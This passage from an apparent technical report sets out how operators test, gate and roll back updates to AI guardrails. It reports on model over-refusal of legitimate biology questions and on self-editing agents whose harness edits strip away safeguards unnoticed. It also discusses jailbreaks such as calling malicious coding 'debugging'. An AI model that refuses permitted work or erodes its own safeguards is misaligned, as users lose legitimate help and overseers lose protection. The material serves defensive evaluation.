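An update can easily change how a model declines, though. Suppose version 2 refuses 2.5% of conversations but does so more gently, often by offering a general outline instead of what the user asked for. If the judge recognises only 75% of these refusals, it reports a rate of 2.85%, slightly below version 1's 2.88%. The comparison then misses the regression, even after both rates are corrected using version 1's sensitivity and specificity.

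*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives an example of labelling errors that depend on the model version. On a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, a keyword rule measured 0.4% over-refusal and Llama Guard 3 measured 3.2%. On fine-tuned versions, Llama Guard 3 usually gave the lower figure. The order probably changed because base models seldom use the stock phrases in the rule.

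The error can reverse the result of a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and the Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared calibration set put it 33 points behind. The judge's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by $J$, so a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch. A judge that only has to recognise refusals should do far better, but a release gate also has to detect much smaller differences.

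Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, but a few hundred labels are too few to show that these rates are the same across models. To detect a drop in specificity from 99% to 98.5% with 80% power, the operator would need about 6,100 human-labelled answers from each version.

### Cheap labels corrected by a small human sample

Prediction-powered estimation avoids having to assume that the judge errs equally on both versions. The judge labels every conversation and people label a small random sample. The operator then measures how far the judge's rate is from the human one on that sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's overall rate:

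$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p}_{\text{all}} - (\hat{p}_{\text{sample}} - \hat{h}_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the judge's refusal rate and $\hat{h}$ the rate according to people.

Suppose the judge marks 2.88% of a day's 200,000 conversations as refusals. People label a random sample of 2,000 of these conversations and find 42 refusals (2.10%), while the judge marks 60 in the same sample (3.00%). The judge overstates the refusal rate by 0.90 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the day is 2.88% − 0.90% = 1.98%.

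A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge only as much weight as it deserves:

$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{h}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{sample}}).$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the previous formula, and with $\lambda = 0$ the judge's labels have no effect. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the best $\lambda$ here is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 2.02%. The 95% interval is about ± 0.38 points, compared with ± 0.61 for the 2,000 human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 5,200 human labels. As the judge gets worse, the best $\lambda$ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human labels alone.

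In a canary, the operator applies the method to each arm separately, using human labels from that arm. If each arm has 70,000 conversations, detecting a rise from 2.0% to 2.5% requires about 4,300 human labels per arm instead of 10,900. At a minute per conversation, labelling both arms still takes about 143 hours, before allowing for repeated conversations from the same user.

The prediction-powered estimate needs a human-labelled calibration set drawn from the traffic being measured. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the set has a different mix of outcomes from the traffic. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use a set with extra refusals, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the set and the traffic. For comparing two versions, though, the prediction-powered estimate is usually safer, because an update is more likely to change the judge's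 error rates than to prevent the operator from drawing a random sample. It can still be inaccurate when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly identified the better model but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

Many judges are hosted models that a provider can update without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether falling scores come from a worse product or a changed judge. A cheap judge rates every output, and a stronger judge rates a random share of them. An e-process, the kind of running score described in the previous section, combines their ratings and raises a "system" alarm if quality seems to have fallen. This alarm alone cannot distinguish a worse product from a stricter judge.

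Li's solution is an anchor set, a fixed collection of outputs that people rated before monitoring began. At regular intervals, the strong judge rates a randomly chosen anchor again. Because the anchors and their human ratings never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's ratings and the human ratings must come from the judge.

A second e-process watches this gap. If the judge gives an anchor a rating $y$ and people gave it $h$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is $g = (y-h+1)/2$. Each new rating multiplies the score by

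$$1 + \lambda\,(g_0 - g),$$

where $g_0$ is the average gap at the start and $\lambda$ is now the size of the bet, chosen only from earlier results. If $g_0$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1 and the judge rates an anchor 0.2 below the human rating, then $g$ is 0.4 and the score grows by 10%. If the judge has not changed, $g$ averages $g_0$ and the bet is fair. This score bets that the judge has become harsher, and a companion score with the sign reversed bets that it has become more lenient. With five kinds of rating there are ten scores, so for a 10% false alarm limit the alarm goes off when any of them reaches 100.

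The attribution rule compares the times of the two alarms:

- If neither goes off, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the system alarm, or no more than a set number of items after it, the verdict is "judge". This grace period is called the guard window.
- If the system alarm goes off and the guard window passes without an anchor alarm, the verdict is "system".

A change in the product cannot affect the anchors, so the risk of wrongly blaming the judge stays below the anchor test's false alarm limit. There is no such limit on the risk of wrongly blaming the product, which happens whenever a changed judge sets off the system alarm and the anchor test does not detect the change in time.

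Li tested the method on human-rated assistant replies and human-rated summaries. Each condition had 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items, and any change started at item 300. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which gave slightly higher ratings, by up to 0.07. With 200 anchors and one re-rating every five items, the method detected the switch in all 60 streams of replies and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. For the replies, detection typically took about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one re-rating every 20 items, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. It never attributed the switch to the product, but this is weak evidence for the attribution rule because the system alarm responds only to falling ratings, as Li acknowledges, and the new judge's ratings were mostly higher.

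A stricter prompt for the same judge was a harder test, because it lowered ratings by up to 0.15 for replies and 0.23 for summaries. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the drop to the product in 29 of 120 streams of replies. Increasing the window to 300 items reduced these errors to 10. For summaries, where the shift was larger and the anchors responded faster, the same increase reduced the errors from 5 to none.

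In half of those 120 streams, the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because a changed judge makes the system alarm untrustworthy. After a "judge" verdict, the operator of a release gate therefore still has to find out whether the update made the guardrail worse.

Li also tested a common alternative, a z-test on a rolling window of recent anchor ratings, repeated at the 5% level after every new rating. The z-test raised a false alarm in 75% of reply streams where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the e-process.

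The main setup costs about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge rate everything. The cheap judge accounts for 0.125 of that, the strong judge's sampled ratings for 0.30 and the anchors for 0.20. Widening the guard window to 300 items raises the total to as much as 0.73. A version costing 0.21 missed most real regressions. The main setup caught 56 of 60 in summaries but only 41 of 60 in replies. These costs exclude the human ratings.

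These tests all used ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, not guardrail decisions. A rating can shift a little on every anchor, but a yes-or-no label on an obvious answer almost never changes. If a refusal judge's specificity fell from 99% to 98.5%, it would make on average one more error in 200 answered conversations and ten more in 2,000. A guardrail operator would therefore probably need many more anchors than Li did.

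### Labelling during a canary

Before the canary starts, the operator should freeze the judge's version, prompt and settings. This is easiest with a model the operator runs itself. Freezing the prompt is as important as freezing the model, since Li's stricter wording changed the ratings more than changing the model did.

The judge should label outputs from both arms in the same period and in random order. If its specificity then falls to 98.5%, two arms that each refuse 2.0% of conversations will both have a measured refusal rate of 3.37%, so the fall will not look like a regression. The operator should remove version numbers and other clues to the arm before people or the judge see an output. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), human annotators worked without seeing which model had written a response or how the judges had labelled it. Removing these clues does not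 hide a version's style, so the operator still needs human labels from each arm.

The judge should also rescore anchors, mixed in with live outputs, throughout the canary. Borderline replies, such as full answers that begin with a warning, make good anchors because their labels are the most likely to change. The estimate of the judge's specificity on ordinary traffic has to come from the random human-labelled sample, because an estimate from these anchors would be misleading.

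If the anchors show that the judge has changed, the operator should pause the decision and relabel the stored outputs from both arms with one version of the judge. The human labels remain valid, but the operator has to compare them with the judge's new labels and recalculate the correction for each arm.

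## Promoting, holding or rolling back an update

The operator has to write the release rule before seeing any results. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools, and most of it also suits guardrails.

The scheme has two phases. In the first, the operator freezes the update and compares it offline with the old version. The update passes if

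$$L_g \geq \delta \quad \text{and} \quad L_r \geq -\epsilon_r \text{ for every protected measure } r,$$

where $L$ is the lower confidence limit on the improvement in a measure. The measure $g$ is the one that the update is supposed to improve, $\delta$ is the smallest improvement worth having, and $\epsilon_r$ is the margin for measure $r$. The update also has to meet fixed requirements, such as limits on data access, that no test score can offset. In the second phase it runs as a canary, and it becomes permanent only if it meets further conditions set in advance.

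### A filled-in decision table

The rule starts with whether the operator wants each category of request blocked or allowed. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk ones, such as developing exploits. They should allow harmless ones, such as debugging. They allow many low-risk requests, such as scanning public systems, but still block a "large fraction" as a safety margin. A gate would need a maximum block rate for low-risk requests, because otherwise nobody could tell whether an update had blocked too many.

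Suppose attackers have discovered that the invented assistant will write malicious code if they call the task debugging. Version 2 has a retrained classifier to stop this and a small edit to the redaction patterns. The operator expects refusals of security questions to rise by 2 to 4 percentage points and nothing else to get worse. It plans a test on 200 examples of the attack, a replay of 100,000 stored conversations, and a one-week canary with 5% of traffic in each arm, which it can extend by a second week if the first is inconclusive. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume every conversation comes from a different user.

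The operator fills in the first three columns before the release and the last two after the first week:

| Measure | Expected change | Limit | Result (95% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack examples blocked | From 30% to over 90% | At least 90% | 97% (94 to 99) | Pass |
| Missed harm outside security, per 100,000 | None | +30 | −8 (−31 to +15) | Pass |
| New leaks in 100,000 texts | None | 3 found | 1 found | Pass |
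| Security refusals | +2 to +4 points | +5 points | +3.1 (1.7 to 4.5) | Pass |
| Security requests wrongly refused | Small rise | +1.5 points | +0.5 (−0.1 to 1.1) | Pass |
| Copyright refusals | None | +2 points | −0.2 (−1.7 to 1.4) | Pass |
| Medical refusals | None | +0.5 points | +0.3 (−0.1 to 0.7) | Hold |
| All other refusals | None | +0.2 points | +0.05 (−0.07 to 0.17) | Pass |

The first three rows come from the offline tests and the others from the canary. The operator promotes version 2 if every interval lies within its limit and the leak count does not exceed three, rolls it back if any interval lies entirely beyond its limit, and holds it in all other cases. Security has two rows because a 3-point rise in refusals could consist mostly of mistakes. Reviewers therefore also check the refusals in both arms against the policy.

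The medical result is inconclusive, so the canary runs for its second week. The interval for both weeks combined is −0.07 to 0.47 points, the other limits still hold, and the operator promotes version 2. Checking twice gives a bad update two chances to pass. The upper end of a 95% interval falls below the true value only 2.5% of the time, so an update that exceeds a given margin passes that test at most 5% of the time over the two checks. An update that changes nothing outside security has about a 48% chance of meeting all three refusal limits there after one week, and about a 90% chance after two.

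If the result had still been inconclusive, version 1 would have stayed in place. Lonkar also keeps the current version when an update is rejected, but advises logging the two outcomes separately because a rejected update needs to be improved, while an inconclusive result calls for a larger test.

Comparing each release with a fixed earlier version guards against a gradual decline over many releases, but that version eventually becomes obsolete as a reference. Lonkar proposes a separate "bridge" test between the old reference and the new one, with its own tolerance. The worst possible total decline is then the current margin plus all the bridge tolerances. For example, a margin of 0.5 points and two bridge tolerances of 0.2 points each allow a total decline of up to 0.9 points.

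The rule also has to specify who can override it. Anyone on call should be able to stop a canary, because a needless stop does little harm. Promoting an update against the rule is riskier, so it makes sense to require a written reason from someone outside the team that built it. That person can accept a result beyond the limit but should not change the limit, so that the log shows an exception instead of a pass.

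Lonkar has tested the scheme only in simulation. Each of the 3,000 simulated campaigns had ten proposed updates, about half of them harmful. When the judge overrated every update by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gate that used its scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. A gate that corrected for the judge's bias accepted no harmful updates, but with 5,000 samples for each purpose it also rejected about a third of the good ones. In another test, the calibration data made the judge look less biased than it was, and the corrected gate accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 campaigns.

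The full guarantee needs far more data than the ordinary intervals in the table, which cover one release at a time. Lonkar's formulas require about 85,000 observations per measure to approve the first update reliably when it clears a limit by 0.10, and about 232,000 for the hundredth. These numbers are large because the formulas control errors across all future updates together and make no assumptions about the variance.

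### Weighing leaks against over-refusals

The limits in the table allow about 610 unplanned extra refusals a day outside security, but only about 20 extra leaks. This is mainly because a leak, such as a phone number shown to a stranger, cannot be undone, whereas a user who is wrongly refused can rephrase or complain, and the operator can fix the guardrail. Over-refusals are also more common and appear in the log, so the operator will probably notice a rise within days, while a rise in leaks can go unnoticed for months.

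A simple cost calculation shows how this affects the false alarm rate. Let $\pi$ be the share of updates that contain a regression, $C_h$ the cost of holding a harmless update and $C_r$ the cost of releasing a bad one. The expected cost is lowest if the operator holds the update whenever

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{data} \mid \text{regression}]}{\Pr[\text{data} \mid \text{no change}]} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_h}{\pi\,C_r}.$$

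If one update in ten is bad and releasing a bad update does nine times as much harm as holding a good one, the right side is 1. Suppose these figures apply to an update that raises refusals by 0.5 points, which adds 1,000 over-refusals a day. If the operator considers a leak as bad as 100 over-refusals, then an update that doubles the leak rate, adding 200 leaks a day, does 20 times as much harm as the rise in refusals, and the right side falls to 1/20.

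Suppose the sample is large enough that the regression would shift the result by three standard errors. For refusals, the best threshold is then 1.5 standard errors, which gives a 7% chance of a false alarm and a 7% chance of missing the regression. For leaks, the best threshold is 0.5 standard errors, which gives a 31% chance of a false alarm and a 0.6% chance of a miss. The leak threshold holds about three in ten harmless updates, but each false alarm may add no more than an afternoon of reading.

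The leak limit in the table follows the same reasoning. If version 2 really added 10 leaks per 100,000 texts, or 20 a day, it would pass about 1% of the time. A limit this strict would also fail a version that added only two per 100,000 about 14% of the time. Leaks that version 2 fixes don't offset new ones, because fixing them doesn't help the people whose data it newly exposes.

A release gate can weigh missed harm more heavily than over-refusal, but missed harm cannot be the only criterion, because a guardrail that refuses every request would then score best. Some over-refusals cause irreversible harm, for example when someone asks about an overdose and gets no answer, which is a good reason to give medical questions their own over-refusal limit. Users do not always report over-refusals to the operator, as a team at Microsoft found.

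Lonkar recommends separate hard constraints for the worst outcomes, because an average hides a rare catastrophe. A sample of traffic can't show that such an outcome never happens. Hard constraints therefore work best for things the operator can check directly, such as whether the guardrail masks every password in a fixed test set.

### When a fix is urgent

Keeping the old version is cautious only if that version is safe. Suppose attackers use the debugging attack to get 300 harmful answers a day from version 1. A week-long canary that keeps 95% of traffic on version 1 would allow about 2,000 more. If the replay shows that version 2 adds at most 600 over-refusals a day, releasing it immediately is better as long as one harmful answer is worse than two over-refusals.

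An urgent release can skip the long canary but not the offline tests, which take only hours. Running it on 5% of traffic for an hour is also worthwhile, because that would reveal crashes. After that, keeping a control arm on version 1 would leave some traffic open to attack, so the operator can instead run version 1 in shadow and have reviewers read the conversations that only version 2 refuses. The release should have an expiry date by which it either meets the ordinary limits or is replaced by a narrower update. It also helps to count how often the team uses this route, since people with a deadline will be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent.

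Severity is easier to judge with criteria agreed beforehand. Anthropic has proposed four criteria for jailbreaks: how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cripple power grids, the company says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity.

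### Rolling back

Rollback means returning to a combination of policy text, thresholds, model and prompt that has already worked, so the operator should store all four as one numbered bundle. Suppose version 2's classifier gives lower scores than version 1's, and the team lowers the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 to compensate. If an engineer restores only the old classifier, it will run with the new threshold of 0.40, a combination nobody has tested, and block many harmless requests.

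Some parts of an update belong together, such as a new model and its system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports that pre-release testing found some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse, and that the company largely dealt with the problem by changing the system prompt on claude.ai. Restoring the old prompt with the new model could bring the problem back.

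The operator also needs a stop condition, a result that ends the canary without further discussion. For version 2, it could be a running score of 20 on refusals, or a single confirmed leak of a kind that version 1 always masks. The score has to exclude security questions, because the intended rise in refusals on them would eventually trigger the stop condition. Lonkar adds that nobody may change the update during the canary, and that the record should identify both versions exactly and include the amount of traffic exposed, any alerts and the reason for a rollback.

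A rollback procedure that nobody has tried may not work. The provider may no longer offer the old model, or the old software may be unable to read data the new version has stored. A drill can reveal such problems while the canary is small. It should measure the time from the alarm to the last request that version 2 handles. If version 2 doubles the leak rate at full traffic, a rollback that takes 24 hours allows 200 extra leaks, while one that takes ten minutes allows one or two.

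Restoring the old configuration does not undo what the new one did. After a leak, the operator still has to find stored copies of the unmasked text, delete them and tell the people affected. Rolling back version 2 would also make the system vulnerable to the debugging attack again. The drill should therefore include a temporary substitute, such as a crude pattern rule that blocks the known wording of the attack.

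### Evidence from teams that use gates

Canaries are common among teams that build products on language models. Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, interviewed 26 people at Microsoft, whose teams all released changes in stages. A new version typically goes to employees first, then to wider groups, and some customers who have signed confidentiality agreements get early access. One interviewee said an early stage had shown a new feature to be "pretty buggy". In a follow-up survey, about 37% of respondents had run A/B tests, and none of those who had called the tests useless.

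These stages can reveal obvious faults, but employees and selected customers are not a random sample, so their refusal rate may differ from the public's. An interviewee recalled that one team learned about overblocking from a power user's public post. Evidence of the benefits is also limited. Fewer than 3% of the people invited to take Nahar and colleagues' survey responded, all at one company, and the survey collected opinions about the methods rather than counts of the bad releases those methods stopped.

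*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports a four-week study of a gate that controlled internal releases of a marketing assistant with no outside customers yet. Over more than 20 releases, the gate ran 38 times on sets of 13 to 133 test conversations and compared five measures with fixed thresholds. It promoted 36 builds, held none and rolled back two. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed a source cited one. Ordinary software tests would have let both builds through.

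This is good evidence that a gate can catch a gross fault in citations, but it is little evidence about guardrails. Removing the safety measure from the rule would have changed none of the 38 decisions. The safety score was also the same across all runs with the same number of tests, so the study cannot show whether the score would have detected a regression. A build could have failed a third of its safety tests without triggering a rollback, although the gate would have held it. Maiorano reports that no promoted build was later rolled back, but the same gate made both decisions.

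The rise in policy violations from 0.00 to 0.12 in *LLM Readiness Harness*, also by Maiorano, comes from a three-line example in an appendix that does not give the number of tests. With 25 tests, the rise would be three violations. In a separate experiment, Maiorano deliberately damaged prompts and tested each on 60 support tickets from each of two datasets. Removing the key safety constraints cut the share of tickets that passed the policy check from over 93% to zero, which any gate would have caught. The gate also rejected a subtler variant whose pass rate fell by about 2 points on one dataset, but that is roughly one ticket, and rerunning an unchanged prompt could easily produce the same difference. The experiment included no harmless edits, so it does not show how often the gate raises false alarms.

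The same paper contains a more realistic regression. A revised prompt made the system faster, but the policy pass rate fell by about 8 points on each dataset, over three runs of 200 tickets. The paper discusses the revision's speed and accuracy but not this drop. A written margin for policy violations would have made the drop hard to overlook.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reports early data in which the safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes cases where the safeguards triggered correctly, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive, not a false positive rate. The announcement does not state whose sessions the data came from. If they came from early testers, the rate for ordinary users might have been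 different.

The average also hides large differences between subjects. Anthropic deliberately made most biology and chemistry requests fall back. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade, though the same question later got a normal answer. Two attempts cannot show whether the classifier had changed or its decisions varied on the same input. Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, but did not say how many.

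On 11 June, the company replaced the hidden safeguard against frontier AI development with a visible fallback, according to the system card's change log. A spokesperson told Fortune that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. The change came two days after launch, so a week-long canary is unlikely to have preceded it.

The next day, a US government export control order led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. By 30 June the company had trained the classifier that blocks the reported bypass, and access returned on 1 July. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier would flag. It said the bypass had exposed no capability that weaker models lacked, so the harm from waiting another week would have been small. But the model was offline, and another week of testing could have meant another week without service. That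 is a reasonable case for a short gate, though it makes measuring and publishing the false positives afterwards more important.

Later announcements describe improvements without giving a false positive rate. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported in August came from its own testing and was measured against a classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. The company says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but it published no miss rate. Kelly, on the vendor Waxell's blog, reports that Anthropic presented Fable 5.1 as having fewer false positives on harmless work. On the Terminal-Bench 4.0 benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its normal safeguards and 60.9% with the looser safeguards for trusted users. The gap is a rough measure of how much the stricter safeguards lowered performance on those tasks, and some of it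 may be chance.

More is known about the search for missed harm. Testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic reports that over 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that makes the model respond as if it had no safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. An outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its single-turn requests for help with cyberattacks, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques.

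There is much less information about over-refusal. The system card reports very low over-refusal rates on harmless prompts in areas such as user wellbeing and bias, but those prompts do not include the cybersecurity and biology questions that led to the complaints. The launch announcement mentions no shadow run, canary, control arm or margin for false positives. Anthropic may have used some of these without saying so, since it had run an earlier safeguard in shadow for a month. It began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives, so it expected to do at least some of that work after the launch.

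## What a passed gate does not show

Version 2 of the hypothetical assistant's guardrail passed every row of its decision table. The table records how the whole system handled two weeks of mostly ordinary traffic and a few prepared tests. Some updates weaken a guardrail without changing any of the figures in the table.

### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

Most assistants have more than one safeguard against the same harm. Suppose reviewers find 180 forbidden conversations in a sample of 10,000, and the operator works out what the main model and the classifier would each do with them:

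| Who would stop the conversation | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 40 |
| Only the main model | 20 | 80 |
| Only the classifier | 30 | 30 |
| Neither | 30 | 30 |

The new classifier misses 60 conversations that the old one caught, but the main model declines all 60. The assistant therefore stops 150 conversations with either classifier, and a replay of the whole system shows no disagreements. If the operator then switches to a cheaper main model that declines only half of what the old one declined, the assistant would let through 10 more forbidden conversations per 10,000 with the old classifier and 40 more with the new one. On the full traffic, those increases are 200 and 800 a day.

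*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies this effect in AI agents that rewrite their own harness, meaning the prompts, notes and rules around a fixed model. An automatic gate tests each edit on a batch of tasks and keeps it if the new harness does better. A deletion is masked if the remaining safeguards still prevent the harm.

The experiments use two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent does chores in apps such as Gmail, and its notes sometimes contain another user's password. In OpsSim, the agent removes old entries from a computer system and can delete ones still in use. Each environment starts with four written safeguards, such as a label naming each password's owner or a rule to ask before deleting. So and colleagues measured the harm under all 16 combinations of these safeguards. They call a harness protected if it causes harm in at most 5% of runs on tasks that contain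 a trap.

They then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of these, a program proposed deleting a randomly chosen safeguard in each round, usually for eight rounds. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely. A batch normally had 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

The simplest gate, called greedy, accepts an edit whenever the agent solves more tasks with it than with the old harness. In AppWorld, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, it accepted 48% of proposed deletions. A gate that required a significant result on McNemar's test accepted 4%. Most of the greedy gate's acceptances were due to chance, since it would have accepted about 36% of edits that changed nothing.

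The table shows six loops per gate. Depth is the smallest number of deletions that would leave the harness unprotected, and it was 2 at the start. The last column gives the rate of password misuse when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final harnesses.

| Gate | Loops that became unprotected | Average final depth | Misuse under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
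| Greedy, plus a harm check on the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Greedy, plus 120 harm runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Greedy, plus tests with one safeguard removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| McNemar's test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

A harm check on the batch has little chance of noticing a masked deletion. By definition, the new harness causes harm on at most 5% of trap tasks, so four independent tasks reveal new harm with a probability of at most

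$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%.$$

The measured rate of new harm was only 1.6%, which lowers the chance to about 6%. Gates that ignored harm accepted 32 masked deletions, and the 114 trap tasks in those batches produced no new harm. The 120-run check in the third row prevented unprotected harnesses, but five of its six loops ended one deletion away from an unprotected harness.

McNemar's test worked well in AppWorld because deleting a safeguard there hardly affected how many tasks the agent solved. But in a version of OpsSim that allowed only three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards really did improve the score, and 7 of 12 loops using McNemar's test became unprotected.

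Larger batches made loss of protection more likely, because they let the gate detect smaller gains, including the gain from dropping a check whose benefit the batch barely measures. In one experiment, the rule to ask before deleting made the agent fail 15% of ordinary tasks, because the owner never replied. In a batch of 20, removing the rule fixes about three tasks, and three improvements out of three give a p-value of 1/8, which is not significant. In a batch of 40, it fixes five or six, and five out of five give 1/32, which is significant. All six loops with batches of 20 kept their protection, and all six with batches of 40 lost it. With batches of 120, most loops lost protection even when the rule made the agent fail only 3% of tasks. The result for batches of 120 is less certain, because they repeated tasks from a pool of 60, and counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the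 10 acceptances in those loops.

Some of the misuse in the table comes from harnesses that were already unsafe under DeepSeek. With the harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek, the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, misused passwords in 30% of runs if the harness came from a gate without a significance test, and in 0.4% if the gate used McNemar's test. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the owner labels. It misused passwords in 2 of 200 runs when the harness kept the labels and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 without the labels. Under two stronger models, the gap between the gates was only 2.5 percentage points. The main danger is therefore reusing a harness with a weaker model, for example to save money.

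The most direct remedy is the fourth gate in the table, which accepts an edit only if the harness stays protected when any one of its safeguards is removed. This gate did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks solved in AppWorld, but it lowered that share by 35 percentage points in the three-step OpsSim because it kept safeguards that slowed the agent down. Another remedy is to freeze the safety text so that no edit can change it. In four loops with free rewriting, harnesses with frozen safety text solved more ordinary tasks than those from any other gate with free rewriting, and misuse under Qwen3-30B was 1.9%.

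Neither remedy is complete. The gate that removes safeguards one at a time still let a language model weaken the wording of one safeguard in all three loops where the model could rewrite freely. Text elsewhere can also undermine frozen rules. GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts, left the password rules intact, but in two of three runs it rewrote the notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored passwords. DeepSeek still followed the rules, but Qwen3-30B misused passwords in 2 of 40 runs with one of these two harnesses and 5 of 40 with the other.

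So and colleagues registered 177 predictions before running the tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims came out as predicted, although most of the other 7 missed a numerical threshold without contradicting the claim. More seriously, an early prediction that deleting safeguards in AppWorld would raise the success rate did not replicate, and they came up with the explanation based on luck afterwards.

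The experiments also do not closely match production guardrails. The safeguards were sentences in a prompt, each environment had one kind of harm, and the experiments proposed deleting a safeguard eight times in a row, which few teams do. The results show that gates can miss this kind of loss, but they don't measure how often. In several other test environments, strong models avoided the harm even without written safeguards.

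The arithmetic does carry over, because a test of the whole system cannot measure protection that is currently redundant. An operator can measure it by running labelled forbidden conversations offline with each safeguard switched off in turn. In the invented example, the classifier alone catches 130 of the 180 before the update and 70 after it. Getting these counts requires running the classifier even on requests that the main model declines, and the classifier's count should have its own limit in the decision table.

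### Ordinary traffic and deliberate misuse

A canary mostly measures how a guardrail performs with people who are not trying to defeat it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a skilled attempt to bypass the invented assistant's guardrail. A canary with 5% of traffic will contain about seven such attempts in a week. If version 1 blocked all seven and version 2 blocked none, refusals in the canary would fall by seven out of about 1,400. Chance alone often produces a gap of 50 between the arms. Reviewers reading a random sample would probably not see any of the seven attempts.

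Attackers also adapt. In its first week, a new guardrail mostly faces methods developed against the old one. Once somebody finds a method that works, they can repeat and share it, so the rate of successful misuse during a canary is a poor forecast of the rate a month later.

A higher refusal rate is not evidence of better protection either. Weidener and colleagues gave three versions of Claude Opus the same 141 biology prompts, five times each. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 usually answered, and no prompts changed in the other direction. The extra refusals were of legitimate research questions, and 4.7 was no better at detecting harmful ones.

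The operator therefore needs a separate set of adversarial tests, written by people trying to defeat the guardrail. *RADE* recommends testing every update on both a permanent regression set and a fresh set with a different mix of inputs. For misuse, the permanent set can hold methods that have worked before, to check that they have not started working again. This set becomes less informative over time, because developers train on similar examples and the guardrail may learn the examples without learning to recognise the method.

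Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe a similar problem with any fixed set of tests: providers may optimise for the tests while behaviour elsewhere drifts. They suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private, and expect this to reduce the problem but not remove it. For a guardrail, the new tests should come from testers who have not seen the training data. The operator also has to run the old version on the new tests. Otherwise, if the share of attacks blocked falls from 97% to 90% between two releases, the operator can't tell whether the guardrail got worse or the testers got better.

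Each test should run several times because an attacker can try again. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents that use tools over many steps, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of the scenarios in a single run, but 11% at least once in ten runs. If every scenario had the same 3% chance of failure, about 26% would have failed at least once in ten runs, so the failures must be concentrated in certain scenarios. The operator can find those scenarios by repeating the tests and counting any that fail at least once.

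Even a perfect score is hard to turn into an error rate. If a guardrail blocks all 200 attempts in a test, the rule of three puts its true failure rate below 1.5%, but only if future attacks are a random sample from the same source. Attackers look for whatever the testers did not think of, which is a reason to continue adversarial testing after release and to add every successful attack to the permanent test set.

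### Changes after the release

A pass applies only to the guardrail, model and mix of traffic used in the test. Many operators rent the model from a provider, who can change it later.

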